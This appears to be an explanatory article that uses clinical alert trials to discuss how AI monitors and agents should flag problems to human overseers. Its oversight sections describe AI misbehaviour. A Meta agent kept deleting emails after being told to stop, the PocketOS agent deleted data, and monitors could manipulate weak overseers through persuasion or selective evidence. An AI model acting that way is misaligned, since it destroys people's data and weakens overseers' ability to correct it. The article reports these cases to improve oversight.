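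The additional fluids did not explain the deaths, though the researchers had suspected them because too much fluid can harm a patient whose kidneys are failing. Neither did the type of clinician who received the alert, nor the number of other alerts clinicians were receiving, which the researchers examined to test for alert fatigue. Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) quotes Wilson as saying there was no "one clear culprit". Wilson and colleagues could not test their remaining explanations. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or made them feel they had to act, perhaps for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes.

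Chance could also explain the finding. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data. At the four teaching hospitals, fewer patients died with the alert (213 of 2,680, or 7.9%) than without it (232 of 2,585, or 9.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died both with the alert and without it. Wilson and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis for further research and warn against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status. They also say ethics boards let them run the trial without patients' consent because an alert seemed to carry little risk, an assumption the researchers now consider wrong.

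### Naming the drugs

Wilson's team next tested an alert that recommended a specific action. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that can affect the kidneys. The alert named the drugs, asked the clinician to consider whether the patient needed them, and linked to the page for stopping them. The recommendation was mild, partly because an ethics board limited how firmly the alert could advise stopping the drugs.

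Clinicians stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. The effect varied between drugs.

| Drug | International guidelines on kidney injury | Stopped with alert | Stopped in usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen | Stop | 82% | 79% |
| Certain blood pressure drugs (RAAS inhibitors) | Consider stopping | 71% | 62% |
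| Proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid | No advice on routine stopping | 22% | 17% |

The alert had the least effect on the use of painkillers, where the guidelines were clearest, because most clinicians were already stopping them. It had more effect on the use of blood pressure drugs, but experts disagree about whether stopping those helps. These drugs lower the pressure in the kidney's filters, which may slow the removal of waste, but they may also improve the blood supply to injured tissue. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, outcomes for patients on these drugs were nearly identical with and without the alert.

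Overall, 23.1% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 25.3% in usual care. This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Among patients taking proton pump inhibitors, the figures were 27% with alerts and 31% with usual care, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02).

That benefit is hard to credit to the advice itself. The alert led about 5 in every 100 of these patients to stop the drug, and about 4 fewer in every 100 had a bad outcome. Stopping the drug could explain the benefit only if it prevented a bad outcome in about four of every five patients who stopped because of the alert. The researchers attributed only about 11% of the benefit to stopping the drug, with a confidence interval of 3% to 45%. The alert may have improved these patients' care in other ways, or the result, which comes from one of three subgroups, may be due to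 chance.

### Advice written for one patient

Wilson's team next thought that kidney injury has too many causes for one standard message to suit every patient. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 4,003 patients at seven hospitals. The alert went to a "kidney action team" of a physician and a pharmacist. Within an hour, they wrote recommendations for the individual patient about tests, fluids, potassium, the blood's acidity and drugs. Once the recommendations were written, the researchers randomly decided whether the patient's own clinicians would see them.

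Because the team wrote notes for every patient, the researchers could count how often clinicians took the recommended actions without seeing the notes. Clinicians carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they received and 24.3% of those they never saw. So about seven in ten of the actions that matched the delivered advice would probably have happened anyway. With an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient, the notes led to roughly one additional action for every three patients.

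Outcomes did not improve. In the group whose clinicians saw the notes, 19.8% of patients died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 18.4% in the usual-care group (difference 1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.1 to 3.8).

A company could test an AI monitor in the same way. The monitor would write a recommendation for every suspicious action, but the company would show developers only a random half of these recommendations. Without the hidden half for comparison, the company might credit the monitor with refusals that developers would have made anyway. The company would have to limit the test to actions it could undo, or run the test in a copy of the system.

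### A specialist at the bedside

In July 2026, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues reported a trial of intervening before kidney injury happened (*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*). They used a machine-learning risk score to find 180 patients at the University of Chicago whose kidneys were still working normally by the usual blood test. A kidney specialist examined half of them, wrote recommendations and spoke to the treating team within six hours.

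The consultations brought no measurable benefit. Kidney injury developed in 42% of patients who had a consultation and 36% of those in usual care, and the peak change in creatinine did not differ significantly. But the trial was too small to reliably detect a reduction in moderate or severe injury of less than about 62%.

Clinicians fully followed 41% of the early recommendations about drugs and fluids, compared with 68% of similar recommendations in usual care. The 68% is based on only 22 recommendations, from consultations for seven patients who already had kidney injury or abnormal blood salts and whose doctors had asked for help. Only 16% of everyone in the trial developed moderate or severe kidney injury, so a doctor with several urgent problems to treat could reasonably put aside early advice about that risk.

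### Whether early treatment works

Churpek and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have seen the early advice as less urgent, or that the advice may not work before the kidneys are injured. Jay Koyner, one of the researchers, said in Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) that further studies are needed to find out which drug changes help at-risk patients without causing other harms.

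The evidence is better for preventing kidney injury after major surgery. Zarbock, Ostermann and Forni (2025), in *A preventive care strategy to reduce moderate or severe acute kidney injury*, used a urine test to find patients at high risk and gave some of them a package of preventive care. Churpek and colleagues report that, among the trial's 1,180 patients, moderate or severe kidney injury developed in 14.4% of those assigned to the package and 22.3% of those in usual care. Adherence to the package was 47% in the first group and 5% in the second.

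That is a much bigger change in care than any of the messages achieved. If the benefit were proportional to the change, the action team's increase of 9.5 percentage points would have reduced bad outcomes by about 1.8 points. That reduction is just outside the confidence interval in the action team's trial, so low uptake may not be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough because the surgical patients had not yet developed kidney injury and the action team's patients had.

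Other studies of kidney alerts are consistent with a modest benefit. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with fewer deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a Chinese trial, tested an alert combined with a package of care. More patients received treatment, but their kidney function was no better.

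### Why the series cannot rank flags and recommendations

The three trials by Wilson's team each compared a different message with usual care. The rate of bad outcomes was 0.4 percentage points higher with the pop-up, 2.2 points lower with the drug alert and 1.4 points higher with the action team's notes. The messages arguably became more specific in that order, but the results did not steadily improve. None of the trials compared two forms of message in similar patients, so the differences between their results may not be due to how specific the messages were.

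Too much else differed between the trials. The drug alert covered only patients taking particular drugs and ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients were sicker. The Chicago trial enrolled people before any injury. Software sent the first two messages, two colleagues wrote the third remotely, and a specialist delivered the fourth in person, so clinicians may have responded to the sender as much as to the content. The suggested actions also ranged from urine tests, which don't treat anything, to stopping a drug. Since Wilson's three trials took place largely in the same group of hospitals, usual care may have improved as clinicians learned from each one.

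A fair comparison of flags and recommendations would randomly assign patients with the same condition to a flag, a recommendation or no message. Both types of message would come from the same sender and use the same facts. The condition would also need to have an effective treatment. Otherwise neither message would improve the outcome, and the trial would provide little evidence about either.

### A coloured icon and fewer deaths

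One trial did find fewer deaths after hospitals displayed a risk level without recommending anything. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested software that looks for signs of worry in nurses' records. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse tends to check on them more often and write more comments than the rules require. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, colleagues rarely look at those comments.

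CONCERN turned these patterns into an hourly estimate of the patient's risk over the next day. It flagged the risk with a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that staff see when they log in. Every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team could see the icon and double-click it to find out what had raised the risk. The icon didn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

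The researchers randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals to show the icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They counted 181 deaths (0.55% of stays) in the group with the icon and 265 (0.95%) in usual care. NEJM Journal Watch puts this at one fewer death for every 250 patients. After they adjusted for differences such as time in intensive care, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Patients in the icon group also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days compared with 7.2.

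Rossetti and colleagues do not report what staff did when an icon turned yellow or red. The clearest sign of how they responded is a 25% higher risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care in the group with the icon. The researchers think staff recognised danger earlier and moved patients while treatment could still help. Doctors may also have visited sooner or taken a nurse's worry more seriously, but the trial can't separate these effects.

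The researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. The adjusted results imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than the same patients would have had in usual care. The counting rule could explain part of the fall in deaths, but it could explain all of it only if nearly all the additional transferred patients had died, which is unlikely.

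The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. If a red icon led staff to discuss such orders sooner, the researchers would have excluded more dying patients from the results for the group with the icon.

An accurate warning about a patient's decline does not always help. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes an earlier trial with 19,116 patients in which software alerted a nurse manager to those at high risk. The software was good at identifying patients who would die or need intensive care, but sending the alerts changed neither outcome. CONCERN reached the whole team and may have given doctors information that only the nurse had, whereas the kidney pop-up relied on a blood test that any doctor could look up.

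Staff in the CONCERN trial also had established responses to a patient in decline, such as calling an emergency team or arranging intensive care. The trial therefore suggests that a flag can be enough when people already know what to do, but it didn't test whether a recommendation would have saved more or fewer lives.

### Changing what people do and knowing what is right

These results are easier to compare if the effect on behaviour is kept apart from the value of the action. Let *d* be the increase in the share of cases in which people take an action because of a message. Let *b* be the average reduction in the risk of a bad outcome in those additional cases, and *c* the harm the message does in other ways, such as by distracting people. Then

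improvement in outcomes = *d* × *b* − *c*.

For the drug alert, *d* was 5.2 percentage points. If stopping a drug spared one in ten of those additional patients a bad outcome, and the alert did no harm, the overall rate of bad outcomes would fall by 0.052 × 0.10, or about half a percentage point. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients to detect that reliably, so 5,060 patients are too few to show whether the advice was useless or was helpful but changed few decisions.

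If the action is harmful, *b* is negative, so a more persuasive message does more damage, as with the delayed treatments in Strom's warfarin trial.

A company that tracks how often developers follow its monitor's recommendations measures only *d*. For the deletion in the PocketOS example, *b* is large and obvious, because refusing the command saves the data. Other warnings have no obvious remedy. If a monitor reports that an agent seems to be cheating on its tests, the developer could discard the work, restart the agent with different instructions or write new tests, but may have no evidence about which works best. The company could try each response on copies of past incidents before it lets the monitor recommend one.

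## When the overseer knows less than the system being overseen

Someone overseeing an AI system that is better at the task than they are may be unable to check a monitor's advice the way a doctor can check a dose warning against a patient's chart. Suppose an agent rewrites a company's payroll software, and the developer who must approve the change doesn't know tax law. If a monitor recommends approving it, the developer can obey or refuse, but has little basis for choosing. Gaube and colleagues note that catching an AI system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can identify them, and that oversight may sometimes be impossible for humans.

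Researchers working on scalable oversight try to make such errors easier to find, usually with help from another AI system. That help resembles the messages a monitor can send.

| Form of help | What the developer receives | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | "Line 212 rounds each employee's tax before adding it up." | Flag with its reason |
| Single adviser | "Approve the change. The totals are right because..." | Recommendation |
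| Debate | One system's case for approving and another's case against | Two opposing recommendations |
| Evidence only | The official tax rule, next to the code that applies it | Facts without a conclusion |

Researchers call a critic's comments "critiques", but they are closer to flags because they are about the AI system's work rather than a decision the overseer has made.

### Critics that find flaws and invent some

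Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight comments from the model. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw to mislead readers, people found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the comments.

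The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws people reported without help and 71% of those reported with help, so the comments did not make people noticeably less accurate. But people with help reported more flaws. Real ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that false ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, another OpenAI team (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The team used these bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On code with naturally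 occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones in 63% of cases.

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also trivial complaints and bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues built a setting that controls how many problems CriticGPT lists, but did not know which setting would help reviewers most. Designers of medical alerts face the same trade-off.

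Human reviewers could filter out some of the false flaws. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than reviews people wrote alone. These contractors could run the code and check manuals. A developer who can't test a critic's claims would probably filter them less well.

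McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who read its comment agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without any comments, they gave similarly poor ratings in only 6% of cases. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Still, the first reviewers had missed some serious errors, and about three-quarters of the critic's reports did not lead reviewers to a serious one.

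The models in both studies are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence of how well current critics perform. Newer critics still need a threshold for reporting doubtful points.

### One adviser or two opponents

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) compared a single AI adviser with a debate. Judges chose between two answers to each question about a science fiction story they had not read. The AIs had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the story. The single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, while the judge asked it questions. In a debate, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers.

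| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues attribute people's lower accuracy with a single adviser to the sessions in which it argued for the wrong answer. People's most common mistake was failing to get the adviser to reveal the quotations that mattered. The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the most convincing. When language models were the judges, they became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive single advisers. In a debate, the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, while a single adviser with the wrong answer had no opponent to expose it.

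*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. In practice, though, an AI adviser is rarely wrong half the time, and it usually argues for the answer it considers right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this more realistic case on nine sets of questions, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. When the adviser could choose its answer, it was right on 88% of questions about a text the judge could not see, 84% of questions on subjects such as mathematics and science, and 71% of questions with images. The adviser convinced judges equally well whether it was right or wrong. In debates, where a second model had to argue against the adviser's choice, judges did much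 better when the adviser was wrong and slightly worse when it was right.

Because the adviser was usually right, debate did not always produce more correct answers overall. On questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate with the single adviser. As with flags and recommendations, the better choice depends on how accurate the adviser is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

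However, language models may be poor substitutes for human judges. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), bases the finding in its title on experiments with debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, and people tended to become more confident whether or not they were right.

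*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. The study gave 192 people difficult questions and access to GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew it was usually right but sometimes wrong. Half read arguments for both answers before talking to the model, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall. The pattern resembles Kenton and colleagues' finding, but with human judges.

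### Evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated the facts an AI assistant finds from the conclusion it draws. Participants checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

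People did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so Jain and colleagues concentrated on those. They ran ten versions of the experiment, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. In a version modelled on debate, people saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".

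| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Cases for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

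Showing people only the search results and quotations helped them when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about seven more points when the fact-checker was right. But it was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so a loss of just over ten points on the others would cancel that gain. The version with just the search results and quotations was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%.

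Quotations may help even when the fact-checker's verdict is wrong, because the fact-checker can find a good source and misread it. A person who sees the source without the verdict can read it correctly.

Jain and colleagues then let the fact-checker decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people who saw the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the combination might do slightly worse on new ones. In a later round, when the participants had become better at the task, evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all.

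The debate version was a weak test of debate because Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides. Participants also had to read twice as much text as in any other version, so many may have ignored it.

Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from documents. Those who saw relevant passages worked faster than those who had the whole document, with comparable quality. Those who saw a language model's explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants in a fact-checking experiment overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. In some earlier studies cited in that paper, few people opened the sources behind an AI system's answer,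 so a monitor should probably quote the relevant lines instead of only linking to them.

Looking for evidence does not always correct a mistake. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Participants knew that the model was usually right, so they may have looked mainly for confirmation.

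### What weak overseers gain and lose

The strongest case for recommendations in scalable oversight is that an overseer who knows little can gain a lot by following good advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined 191 difficult questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People answered 28.4% correctly when working alone and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

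However, the model alone scored 37.7%, so people could have done almost as well by copying its first choice every time. The advice improved their accuracy but didn't clearly help them catch the model's mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. Their reanalysis suggests that participants may have answered the questions they knew themselves and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

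Supporters of recommendations can rightly reply that, if the aim is to get the most right answers, an overseer should copy a model that is better than they are. But a company that wants only the model's answers does not need an overseer. The overseer is there for the cases in which the model is wrong, and in those cases the model's help can make the overseer's decisions worse.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this damage on 3,957 AI safety questions, such as whether a model is being deceptive or an agent's plan is dangerous. They collected judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each question. One method of assistance showed people three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and without the model's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts,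 answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | People alone | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Divided question (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. They also missed more of the detailed dangerous plans by AI agents, with misses rising from about 10% when they worked alone to 19% when they saw three possible answers and 15% when the model divided the question. They became better at recognising safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans.

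Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In one set of questions about deception, the model's first choice was sometimes wrong while one of its two alternatives was right. Of the people who picked one of the three answers in those cases, only 11% picked the right one. They didn't know which answer the model preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. The model's first choice may just have looked more plausible to them.

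Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between forms of help are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Each method also used a different model. Rishub Jain was a lead researcher on this study and on those by Xu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent. Evidence without suggested answers worked best in the first study, but neither newer study tested it.

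### A monitor with a blind spot

Random mistakes are fairly easy to reduce. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, but it is right only 90% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. A monitor that misapplies a tax rule will do so in every change to the payroll software that involves the rule, and asking it again won't help. Another monitor built on a similar model may make the same mistake.

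One reason to keep human overseers even when they are less accurate than the monitor is that they may catch mistakes it misses. Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than two models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). On 12.7% of all questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing correctly between the people and Sonnet would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. No method the researchers tried came close to that, and on average their methods did no better than the more accurate of the two.

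Overseers might also learn from experience that a monitor is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered the questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often the adviser persuaded participants.

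When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the good adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, which was not a reliable difference. People started out trusting the adviser and lost that trust only when they saw that it was wrong.

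Five short conversations provide much less experience than months of working with a monitor would. But more experience may not help if the overseer rarely finds out which messages were right. A company could supply feedback by including cases with known answers, such as old changes that an accountant has already checked.

Evidence can help even without feedback. If the monitor quotes the tax rule it relied on, an accountant can notice that the rule applies to a different year. The accountant can use knowledge the monitor lacks, and doesn't need to know how often the monitor is wrong.

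### A monitor that aims to persuade

A monitor can become persuasive without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on human ratings, and people may give high ratings to comments that sound right. Saunders and colleagues warned that if people don't check carefully, a model might learn to produce work that looks good but has flaws they tend to overlook. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the danger that advanced systems will learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases, which is called "judge hacking".

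A recommendation from such a monitor may carry no information. If the monitor would argue for refusal equally well whether the payroll change was right or wrong, its argument should not change the developer's mind. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, advisers who argued for the truth had only a limited advantage, and only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Conversations were considerably more persuasive than a fixed message that stated the answer. A company that doubts its monitor's motives might therefore prefer short messages in a set format to a monitor that can argue back.

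Checkable evidence limits what a monitor can achieve through persuasion, because good writing can't change whether a quotation is in the source. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying what advisers could show a language-model judge. The judge was least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations, because an adviser with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was more accurate with both, and most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than they helped the judge.

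A monitor can mislead people with true facts by choosing which ones to show. Suppose it can examine 20 independent features of a harmless change, and each has a 10% chance of looking suspicious. The chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A monitor biased toward refusal could therefore usually show the developer a real feature that looks suspicious. The developer would also need to know about the other 19 features, so the monitor should list every check it made and its result.

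A second system assigned to find what the first left out could also help, which is the main argument for debate. However, it will not expose a blind spot that both systems share. Tim Miller's evaluative AI also shows evidence on both sides, but if a single system supplies that evidence, it can still be selective.

The best evidence for a weak overseer is something they can check without being an expert. The developer may not be able to judge an argument about tax law, but can run last month's payroll through the old and new software and compare the results. If one employee's tax has changed by £200, the developer can look up the correct figure on the tax authority's website or ask an accountant about that case. The monitor's most useful message might be "Compare the tax for employee 1047", even if the monitor is wrong about why the results differ.

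Some warnings can't be reduced to a test like this. Khan and colleagues note that a stronger model may have knowledge that it can't easily cite or that no tool can easily verify. A monitor might report that an agent's research plan is likely to fail because it resembles many unsuccessful ones, without being able to identify a particular mistake. The overseer then has to rely on the monitor's record, which is useful only if someone has checked which of its earlier warnings were right.

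## How AI agents should raise concerns with people

An agent can also report on its own work, without a separate monitor. When the PocketOS agent's credentials failed, it could have stopped and told the developer. It was well placed to do so because it encountered the problem first and had a record of what it was trying to do. But an overseer who relies on such reports is trusting the system they are supposed to check.

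### Six responses to one problem

Suppose the agent is about to delete storage volume V-31 and finds signs that it holds live data. The agent could respond in six ways.

| Response | In the database case | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ask permission | "May the agent delete V-31?" | A yes or no |
| Ask for clarification | "Does 'fix staging' include replacing its storage?" | What they meant |
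| Report a concern | "V-31 seems to serve production." | A decision about what to do |
| Propose a course of action | "Leave V-31 alone and create a new volume for staging." | Agreement, or a better idea |
| Decline to continue | "The agent will not delete V-31 and has stopped." | New instructions, or another way to get the work done |
| Act without being asked | The agent cancels an exposed access token, then tells the developer | Nothing until afterwards |

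Asking permission makes sense when the agent has understood the task and only needs approval for a step. If it has misunderstood the task, a clarifying question is more useful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. If the assistant had asked permission to delete 200 files, the user would probably have refused, but the assistant still wouldn't have known what the user wanted. Asking whether to delete the files or sort them into folders would have established both what the user wanted and whether the assistant could delete anything.

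Acting without being asked is risky even when the agent means to prevent harm. In the database case, another service might depend on the token, so cancelling it could cause customers to lose access. The agent would be guessing about parts of the company it can't see.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

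Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one. Several of the rules Mowshowitz describes concern when a model should speak up:

- It should seek clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative.
- It should check with users who might not stand by their request after thinking about it.
- It should report evidence of misalignment or weakened oversight, and any disagreement with decisions people have made.
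- It should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.
- It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

OpenAI therefore wants its models to propose remedies but leave the choice to people. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out why they might regret it, but it should not act as if the user has already decided what it predicts they will eventually want. In the database case, the agent could suggest a new volume but could not create one just because it expected the developer to agree.

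OpenAI may have weakened these rules by moving the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, because users could already do much the same. A developer who tells an agent to ignore side effects may still be turning off the rule that would have made it pause.

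Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, and tries to explain any rules it does include. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* takes a similar approach to when an agent should ask the user a question. Agents often meet situations their plan didn't cover. They can resolve some of these by looking up information, but others depend on preferences or intentions that only the user can settle, and the model has to recognise which is which. For example, the PocketOS agent could have looked up which service used the volume, but only someone at the company could have said whether it still needed the data.

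OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says agents should fill in missing details themselves but carefully control their real-world effects. So both companies want agents to settle small matters alone and consult people about important ones. OpenAI is more explicit that agents should propose a remedy, while Anthropic's guidance on agents focuses on which questions to leave to the user.

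Rules are easier to test, but someone has to anticipate each situation they cover. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An agent that uses judgement can handle cases nobody foresaw, but the company deploying it will find it harder to predict when it will stop.

Neither text guarantees how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. When OpenAI measured compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. OpenAI has since released newer models, and an overall score does not show how reliably a model reports a problem during a long task.

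The software developer Patrick Lambert thinks instructions are the wrong place for such controls. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, cites someone working on AI at Meta whose agent began deleting emails in bulk and carried on after being told to stop. Lambert objects that the same model both chooses an action and interprets the instruction against it. Earlier instructions can also drop out of the limited text a model can process at once. A company can train an agent to ask before it deletes anything, but should also have separate software that holds the deletion until someone answers.

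### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude worked per turn in Claude Code before auto mode existed. A turn began when Claude started work and ended when it finished, had a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

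Users with about 10 sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run without any manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving each step. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help. And 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so not every interruption is oversight.

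Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Another Claude model sorted the reasons for Claude's stops and people's interruptions, using samples of 500,000 of each.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
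| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a login or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

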